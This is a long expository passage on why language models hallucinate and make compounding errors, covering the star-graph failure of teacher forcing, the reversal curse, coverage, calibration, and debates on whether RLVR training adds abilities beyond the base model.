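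The model in that last proof gets every birthday in its training data right, including those that appear only once, and makes all its errors on birthdays that never appear. The result therefore doesn't imply that models get facts wrong when they appear only once. The number of such facts matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. A real model probably also recalls facts that appear only once less reliably, which would add further errors.

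A larger corpus does not necessarily have a smaller share of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections that follow a power law, with a few very common items and many rare ones, a constant fraction of items appear exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, which leaves some repeated facts appearing only once.

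### Capitals, birthdays and letter counts

The bound on the error rate depends on the kind of fact. Country capitals appear so often in training text that their one-off rate is essentially zero, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. Einstein's birthday also appears often. But a private person's date of birth may appear only in an obituary, so the bound is higher for dates like these.

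References to books and articles fit the pattern less well. Authors and publishers promote their work, so a typical title appears on personal pages, in CVs and in several indexes. The one-off rate should therefore be low, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, and that a network may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. That is plausible, but it means that one-off facts do not explain invented references.

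Letter-counting errors have a different cause. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials, though the correct answer is one. The rule for counting letters is simple and examples are plentiful, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" and has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that V3 was a poor model for the task, assuming that the two had similar training data.

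Their theorem also covers poor models, since a model that cannot separate valid from invalid responses must misclassify many of them. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are the clearest case. The right ending for "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and if the sentence starts with "He" it is "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model gives "her" the same probability after either prompt, and likewise "his". Averaged over the two prompts, it must be wrong at least half the time. A longer context would help here, but more data would not. If a birthday is missing from the training data, no improvement to the model can supply it, and only data that includes the date would help.

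### Experiments with controlled corpora

Testing the relationship requires a corpus in which every fact and its frequency are known. Miao and Kearns (2025) built two such corpora for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which *PNAS* published in February 2026.

The first experiment used film data from IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns varied how unevenly the facts repeated, drew 10,000 training statements each time, and trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before. Each model then generated 10,000 new statements. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

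With zero miscalibration, the minimum rate of false statements under the bound would have been nearly 100% at the top of that range. But miscalibration rose with the monofact rate, which lowers the minimum. Miao and Kearns say they used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check it. The results therefore support the predicted direction but do not confirm the size of the effect. Part of the rise in false statements may also have occurred because, with the number of training statements fixed, fewer repeats mean more different facts to learn and more ways for a bigram model to combine an actor from one film with the director of another.

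For the second corpus, they generated 10,000 fictional biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, home town and employer. They fine-tuned four fairly small models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, on samples with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models trained on fewer one-off facts hallucinated less and also learned faster.

Miao and Kearns then tried to reduce hallucination by making the models miscalibrated. Late in the training of T5-Small, on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Errors on direct questions, such as a prompt to complete someone's birthday, barely changed. Without the repetition, those errors would have kept falling slowly while hallucination remained high, so the repetition gave up some accuracy.

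The same treatment made hallucination worse in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating examples at the start of training instead reduced hallucination in these two models, but only by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the models. These mixed results are compatible with the theorem because miscalibration makes a lower error rate possible but does not guarantee it, as with the three models of missing birthdays.

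The test used small models and artificial facts, and it is not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the journal's two listed reviewers have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala.

### Whether false statements are inevitable

Kalai and Vempala say their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of their paper. The result applies to models that match the distribution of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from that distribution. The 2025 preprint gives a simple example of a system that never hallucinates. It answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

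Other researchers, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* to have proved that hallucination is unavoidable. They define it as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They use results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the result holds whatever the model's design, training data or prompt, and a model cannot remove its own hallucinations by reasoning more carefully. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also argues that hallucination is inevitable, as its title indicates.

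The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" seems to be one, because it differs from the true answer. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Their database system declines nearly every problem, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem about general problem solvers. But the theorem doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods when it could abstain, and whether it must is the more important question for a user who wants to avoid being misled.

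The proofs also differ in whether they give an error rate. Even if every model must fail on some question, the failures could be too rare for anyone to notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection in their title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and add in the subtitle that innate inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with models in practice. The singleton bound does give a rate, which can be large, but it applies only to models that remain calibrated to their training text.

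Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration causes hallucination. They define a model's innovation as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model must innovate to hallucinate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. A calibrated model with many missing facts has to innovate, which is why the original theorem holds. But giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops making new statements. For example, the second model in the birthday table is miscalibrated but still states an arbitrary date with certainty.

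One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds became weaker as the corpus grew, so they needed an extra assumption to rule out the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava also show, without that assumption, that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

The conclusion that a model must either repeat its training data or make things up depends on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava note that the framework defines truth only by what the source can produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. A correct sum that no one had written down would also count as one, which is why Kalai and Vempala left such facts out of their theorem.

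New statements can be valid when there are patterns to learn. Das and Srivastava cite a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed that an algorithm given only valid strings from an unknown formal language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. But Kalai and colleagues describe later work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

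The theory suggests that a chatbot's errors need different remedies depending on their cause. A better model can reduce errors on arithmetic and letter counts, and a search engine can supply a birthday that the training data lacked. If the search finds nothing, the model will probably make an error unless it abstains. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual ways of scoring models discourage abstaining.

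## When predicting from correct prefixes teaches the wrong rule

Models can also go wrong because of the order in which they predict tokens, and critics have made two separate arguments about how. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that small errors compound as a model generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning accurate predictions during training. A program that catches mistakes during generation can help with compounding errors, but it can't supply a skill the model never learned.

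### Errors that compound during generation

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of an error at each token, and a single error ruins the answer. A 100-token answer then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 37%, and a 200-token answer about 13%. With an error rate of e and n tokens,

P(all tokens right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun made this argument in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), in which he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He still held to his conclusion in September 2025, when he told a seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

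*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) sets out the formula's three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Real models depart from all three, though not always in ways that reduce errors.

Some tokens matter far more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a 0.004% chance of success. If only 90 of those tokens can go wrong, the chance is 40%. The chance still falls exponentially with length if the tokens that can go wrong remain a fixed share of the text. The paper suggests that their number grows more slowly than the text, perhaps up to a limit,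 but does not measure this.

The same formula also implies that small improvements in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes this point, then tests whether accuracy per step stays constant.

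In one experiment, models received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15.

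Accuracy fell over successive turns partly because errors led to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, its accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were no less prone to this. The researchers attribute the effect to training, since a model trained to continue text will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no mistakes, so length itself contributed to the decline.

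LeCun's formula therefore overestimates the accuracy of models that answer directly, but it seems to underestimate the accuracy of models that reason in writing first, because earlier mistakes did not have this effect on them. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart R1 could do more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 did over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did 432.

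### Recovering from a mistake

Even a modest ability to recover from errors keeps a model's chance of being on track from falling toward zero as the text gets longer. Suppose a model on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, and a model off the track has a 10% chance of returning. The chance of being on track then settles at about 91%. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that includes recovery fits systems that use a proof checker better than LeCun's formula does, but reports no results.

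Other researchers have measured how well models recover from errors by inserting one into a partly written solution and letting the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports some recovery in every model tested, including those not specially trained to reason. All of them except R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

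*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B recovered from 42.7% of the errors inserted into school arithmetic problems and 81.9% of those inserted into harder mathematics problems. Models in the R1 family visibly corrected fewer than 6% of the arithmetic errors, but in 55–78% of cases they gave the right final answer while leaving the error uncorrected in their reasoning. A correct answer can therefore follow a faulty derivation, which complicates judging answers by checking the written steps.

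A model that visibly backtracks does not always recover, either. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Isolated early repairs were often compatible with correct reasoning, but wrong solutions more often contained larger reversals that persisted and clustered towards the end.

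Imitation seems to be a poor way to teach models to recover from errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificially inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the inserted errors covered the plausible ones. A likely reason is that prepared examples differ from the text the model goes on to generate, which is also the basic mismatch in teacher forcing. Reinforcement learning, now the main way to teach self-correction, avoids much of that mismatch because the model trains on its own attempts. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) instead changes how the model generates text, by going back to resample a token based on the tokens after it, which requires extra computation.

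### A path-finding task that defeats teacher forcing

Bachmann and Nagarajan's criticism applies even to very short answers. In their task, several arms lead out from a start node, and the model must find the arm that ends at a given goal. A small case has two arms:

7 → 12 → 31 → 4

7 → 58 → 26 → 90

The model receives the connections in random order, together with the start (7) and the goal (4), and must output 7, 12, 31, 4. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal. Only 31 leads to 4, only 12 leads to 31, and 12 directly follows the start.

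Under teacher forcing, a model can get most of the answer without this method. When it predicts the node after 12, its input already includes 12, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 12 and copy the other end. The same rule gives 4 after 31. The rule works just as well on the wrong arm because it doesn't use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

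A model can't determine the first step by copying, because 7 connects to both 12 and 58. If it follows connections perfectly and gives each arm a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2 on that step and zero on the other two. Its average loss is 0.231 and its perplexity is 1.26, but it picks the wrong arm half the time.

In principle, the remaining loss on the first node could still teach the model to work backwards. The later nodes spell out the intermediate stages of that method, but they provide no training signal once the model can copy them. The model would have to find the whole chain of lookups at once, because a chain with one wrong lookup predicts the first node no better than guessing. With ten candidate operations at each of five stages, there are 100,000 chains to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue from informal reasoning and experiments, without a formal proof, that this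 search takes exponential time under certain assumptions.

### The results, and a partial repair

They tested a small Transformer trained from scratch (GPT-Mini), OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs, and the test graphs had the same shape with different labels. The results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages of paths completely right, were:

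| Arms | Nodes per path, with the start | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Training without revealed prefixes | Ordinary training on reversed paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, GPT-2 Large, GPT-Mini and Mamba did no better than guessing. To check that the models had learned the copying rule, Bachmann and Nagarajan placed them on the first node of a random arm. Except on the graphs with 20 arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

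In the last column, the model output the path from goal to start, so every step was a simple lookup. GPT-Mini and Mamba also did this almost perfectly on all but the 20-arm graphs. The architectures could therefore learn the backward method, but ordinary training on forward paths did not teach it to them. Once GPT-Mini had the correct first node, it completed even paths of length 40 with little loss of accuracy, so errors were not building up with length either.

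In another experiment, GPT-2 Large trained on the first node alone and still did no better than guessing. This ruled out interference from the easy nodes as the only cause of the failure.

To train without revealing correct prefixes, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes in the input with a dummy symbol, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. This method worked for GPT-2 Large on four of six graphs (one of them, with ten nodes per path, is not in the table), for GPT-Mini only on the simplest, and for Mamba on none. Most failures probably occurred because the models couldn't fit even the training data without a shortcut. Developers have since tried milder versions that predict several tokens, or a summary of the coming text, alongside the next token.

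Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no program added afterwards could extract a plan from a model that had failed in this way. On the star graph, though, a checker could still find the right path by rejecting any path that missed the goal and requesting another. If the model's guesses varied, a graph with two arms would take about two attempts. The plan would then come from the search rather than the model, and the number of attempts grows quickly as choices are added. With ten two-way choices in a row and a check only at the end, a model that guessed each one would need about 1,000 attempts on average. Checking answers helps far more when the model already gives the right path a reasonable probability.

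### Facts that models recall in only one direction

The star graph is hard in one order and easy in the other, and factual recall can have the same problem. The chain rule holds in any order, so for a sentence that mentions Paris before France,

p(Paris) × p(France | Paris) = p(France) × p(Paris | France)

Ordinary training fits only the left-hand side. The probabilities on the right follow from it by Bayes' rule, but computing them would mean summing over everything that could have come before "France", and the loss does not train the network to do that. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) is named after this failure, in which a model can predict optimally in the order it trained on but poorly in another. The best-known case is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has only read sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" can learn to say which country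 Paris is the capital of, but not to name the capital of France.

Kitouni and colleagues tested this with made-up pairs of keys and values. After ordinary training, a model retrieved values from keys 100% of the time but keys from values 0% of the time. Adding copies of the text with all the tokens reversed did not help, because this also reversed names made of several tokens. When they instead hid a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and trained the model to fill them in from the rest, it reached 100% in both directions. This training also raised accuracy on a star graph from 50% to 100%.

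The gains were smaller on real text. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia passages, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral correctly answered 21% of forward questions, which follow the order of the text, and about 5% of backward questions, which reverse it. Among models with 100 million parameters, random hiding raised accuracy on backward questions from 4.3% with ordinary training to 7.9%, but lowered it on forward questions from 14% to 11%. Predicting arbitrary tokens from arbitrary context is harder to learn, which Kitouni and colleagues consider the method's main limitation.

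One-directional recall is another cause of hallucination, which the theorem about missing birthdays does not cover. A model that has memorised a database of footballers, with each name listed before the player's position and nationality, may still give wrong names when asked for players who match a description. The facts are in the training data, but the model was never trained to predict a name from the attributes. Famous facts usually appear in both orders in the corpus, so the problem should mostly affect obscure ones.

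### From small tasks to large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not demonstrate this failure in very large models, and they say it is unclear whether it extends to ordinary text. They conjecture that a model trained only on novels would learn to write each resolution from the revealed backstory instead of planning both together, and so would produce arbitrary plot twists with contrived resolutions.

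Pretraining does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on star graphs and again got accuracies of 50%, 20% and 5% with two, five and twenty arms. They then kept next-token prediction but changed the data, mixing ordinary examples with ones that had a piece of the later path inserted between two special markers before the difficult first step. In the small example, the answer might read 7, [31], 12, 31, 4.

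On graphs with short paths, accuracy rose to 100%, even when the model output the path directly, without an inserted piece. Next-token prediction can therefore teach the task if the training text presents the tokens in a helpful order. On a graph with longer paths, accuracy stayed at about 50% when the model answered directly, but a version trained on randomly chosen pieces reached 91% when it first generated a later piece of the path.

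Ordinary training failed only partly on a less artificial task. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models to carry out Tarjan's algorithm, which finds groups of nodes in a graph that can all reach one another. Models trained the ordinary way scored almost perfectly on small problems but only 27% on the largest. Inserting randomly chosen later steps raised that score to 48%.

Written reasoning can avoid this failure in a similar way. A model can work backwards from the goal in its reasoning, then output the path forwards, so that the hard first step only requires copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that training on such reasoning would avoid the failure, but point out that it is unclear how to supply this reasoning for tasks such as story-writing. Most published text leaves out the author's planning.

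Large models can also plan ahead without writing out a plan. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had output any of the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The candidate rhyme therefore influenced the words that led up to it.

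This is good evidence against the claim that a model trained on next tokens can only improvise one word at a time. It does not contradict the star-graph results, because planning a rhyme is probably much easier to learn than planning a path through a star graph. The rhyme is only a few words away, and even a rough idea of it helps the model predict the words before it. On a star graph, a partly correct chain of lookups doesn't improve any prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't show how much of this ability came from next-token prediction alone.

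## What the pretrained base supplies, and whether it is the right base

A checker can pick out a right answer only if the model produces one, and reinforcement learning can reward only responses that have been generated. Later training therefore needs the base model to assign some probability to good responses, though that probability can be small. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, 300 attempts will include at least one success 95% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, all 300 attempts will almost certainly fail. Researchers call the probability a model assigns to good responses its coverage.

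### Coverage and loss can rank models differently

Suppose two models sample answers to ten prompts, each of which has one good answer, and a perfect verifier picks out that answer whenever it appears among the samples.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good answer | 0.9 on nine prompts, one in a million on the tenth | 0.2 on all ten |
| Mean loss (nats) | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Prompts solved with 1 sample, on average | 8.1 | 2.0 |
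| With 10 samples | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| With 100 samples | 9.0 | 10.0 |

Model A has the lower loss and is much better with a single sample. With eleven or more samples, Model B solves more prompts, and with 100 it almost certainly solves all ten. Model A would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance of solving the tenth.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this difference with a "coverage profile". It is the probability that

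p_reference(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a random prompt and y is a response from a reference distribution, which could be the pretraining corpus or an expert at some task. The profile counts gaps, so a low value is good. If the reference always gives the good answer, the profile at N = 100 is 0.1 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

They prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a model gives a good response a hundredth of the probability that the reference gives it, the model needs about a hundred times as many samples to produce it. With a number of samples proportional to N, the expected shortfall in reward is therefore about as large as the profile at N. (A model could also succeed with a correct response that the reference never gives, so the necessity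 holds for tasks in general and not for every single one.)

The corpus must also contain good responses. If 10% of its relevant text is correct, a model that covers that text well needs roughly ten times as many samples as it would if all of the text were correct.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Writing KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence over whole responses,

coverage profile at N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

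For the two models above, this bound is 0.41 for A and 0.45 for B, while the true values are 0.1 and 0. The bound is correct, but it ranks the models in the wrong order. It also becomes useless for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats, and the bound guarantees a profile of at most 0.1 only with more than 10⁴³ samples.

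### Why next-token prediction can still give good coverage

Real models do much better than that bound suggests. *The Coverage Principle* explains why with a simple case. Suppose a response occurs once in 10,000 texts and the training set has 1,000. The response has a 90% chance of never appearing in training, in which case a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss on new text is then infinite, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. But its coverage is excellent, because it misses only one response in 10,000.

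The paper's main theorem extends this to a broad class of models. If a model gives a training response 1/N of the probability that the source gives it, the model's loss on that response is ln N higher than the source's, which is 4.6 nats for N = 100 and 9.2 for N = 10,000. A model with many such gaps would fit the training data worse than the true distribution does, so it can't be the best fit. The argument limits how often the model gives a response far too little probability, without having to limit the total loss. The bound on coverage therefore doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the text, and its main term shrinks as N grows. In this sense coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy, because with limited data a model can cover new text well while its loss on that text is still high.

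The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Neither assumption quite holds in practice. The paper also analyses stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, in a simplified setting with a single pass over the data. In this setting, coverage can get worse in proportion to the length of the text, but rescaling the updates removes that dependence.

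In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage predicted success better than divergence did. Developers can't compute the coverage profile for a real corpus because nobody knows the true probabilities, but the paper proposes substitutes for choosing between saved copies of a model. The paper proves its result for best-of-N sampling, but for reinforcement learning it says only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for methods such as GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

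### How much a base model's probabilities reveal about its accuracy

A base model can also estimate how reliable its answers are, and later training could use these estimates to teach it when to abstain. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also propose an answer and then give a useful probability that it was true. When the team trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, this ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

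Reinforcement learning can damage this calibration, as the GPT-4 charts and Nakkiran and colleagues' tests of newer open models showed.

A reward for correct answers tends to push a model's probability for its best answer above the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the best candidate has a 60% chance of being right and the second-best has 40%. A model that picks between them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but it would be right 60% of the time if it always gave the first. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer from 60% towards 100%, although its chance of being right is still 60%.

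The model may still have the information internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports on 13 saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from its RLVR training. The researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. For one kind of mistake, the probes ranked a faulty case above a sound one 80–84% of the time, with no clear trend over training. A probe could tell early copies from late ones by activity at the final answer, but hardly at all by activity during the reasoning.

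If that holds more widely, reinforcement learning damages calibration mostly by changing how a model turns its internal information into answers, and further training might repair this. However, the study did not measure calibration. Its first copy of the model had already been through earlier post-training and 200 steps of RLVR, so the study has no comparison with the base model. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

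### Whether RLVR adds abilities or selects among them

RLVR raises the chance that a model's first answer is right. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even in many attempts. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of them trained by RLVR. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, RLVR raised first-attempt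 accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

With enough attempts, a model might reach a correct number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it solved, which it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

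Their further claim, that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model, has weaker support. It rests partly on the low perplexity the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. They measured this on only two problems, and because perplexity averages over tokens, a low value can hide one decisive token that the base model would almost never have produced.

The usual explanation is that RLVR learns from the model's own samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when none of the samples for a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. Developers often draw eight samples per problem. If the model has a 0.1% chance of success on each sample, at least one of the eight will be correct less than 1% of the time.

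Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions from a stronger one, does not have this limit. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The base model's network could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it needed solutions from a stronger model to do so.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that the questions RLVR models stopped solving outnumbered those they began to solve, even though their first answers improved. Bangera and Gupta describe work by Karan and Du that matched RLVR's results without further training, by using likelihood to guide resampling from the base model. So for problems of this kind, the base model could already produce good answers, and they were fairly easy to find.

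### Gains that the totals hide

If a model's pass@256 falls, it has lost more problems than it has gained, but it may still have gained some. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable, while a larger number of others were no longer solved.

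They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 is already almost 1, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. It can still concentrate the model's probability on a few favoured solutions and make others less likely. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Since there were no right answers to reward on those problems, the training worked only by making the sampled wrong answers less likely.

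They then built a gated method that gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips any it solves in at least half of eight attempts. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, and the second is the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Test | Base model | RLVR, 20 passes over the data | RLVR, 5 passes | Gated RLVR |
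|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Much of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported therefore looks avoidable. Stopping early is enough to prevent most of it, but lowers first-attempt accuracy by two or three points on most of the tests. The evidence that RLVR extends what a model can do is weaker. At 256 attempts, gated training matches but does not beat the base model on three of the four tests. The fourth, AIME 2025, has 30 problems, so the 10-point gain there is three problems. A base model may also fail a problem 256 times even though it can occasionally solve it. If its true success rate is one in 500, it will fail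 256 times in a row 60% of the time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also think part of the early gain in first-attempt accuracy comes from putting answers in the expected form. When they relaxed the rule about where an answer had to appear, the base model's scores rose on every test.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a related argument that RLVR can create abilities by improving the steps they consist of. Training on small tasks the model can already solve, it argues, sometimes lets the model build longer solutions that were absent before. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but in a realistic number of attempts the model goes from practically never solving the problem to solving it regularly.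 On this account, the two camps are partly describing the same change at different scales.

Results also depend on how well the base model already does in the area. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pretrained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Coverage shrank in these networks but not in networks that started from random values. Training on the rare digits helped at first, then made the networks forget the common ones. In language models too, they found that training on a mixture of problems mostly improved the easy ones. They suggest that a base model has little to forget in areas where it is weak, so new abilities show up in the totals, whereas in mathematics the forgetting hides them.

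Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Bangera and Gupta found no change in how their model represented arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RLVR and active by the end, and interprets them as abilities that RLVR built from scratch. Both could be right, since the first study looked for a particular signal and the second searched for anything that changed.

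OLMo 2 is also a counterexample to the claim that RLVR always narrows a model. Its pass@256 on school arithmetic rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but Bangera and Gupta tested 128 problems this way, so the difference is three problems.

On current evidence, most of what RLVR achieves in mathematics seems to come from the base model, with RLVR adding a little beyond what that model can already do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of at most 32 billion parameters, trained briefly on mathematics and code. It does not cover large developers training for far longer on many kinds of task.

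The losses matter most for systems that search. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that the problems a model rarely solves are the ones where repeated attempts and a verifier help. A model that can no longer solve them gives better first answers, but its repeated attempts contain fewer correct answers for a verifier to find.

### Sutton's objection that imitation has no goal

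All these studies take pretraining on text as given. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who received the 2024 Turing Award, thinks it is the wrong place to start. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen if it acted. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, or initial beliefs that experience can then correct. Sutton replied that a prior has to be about something. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a belief about it can be true or false. In his view, text prediction has no goal, so there is no right thing to say for a prior to be about.

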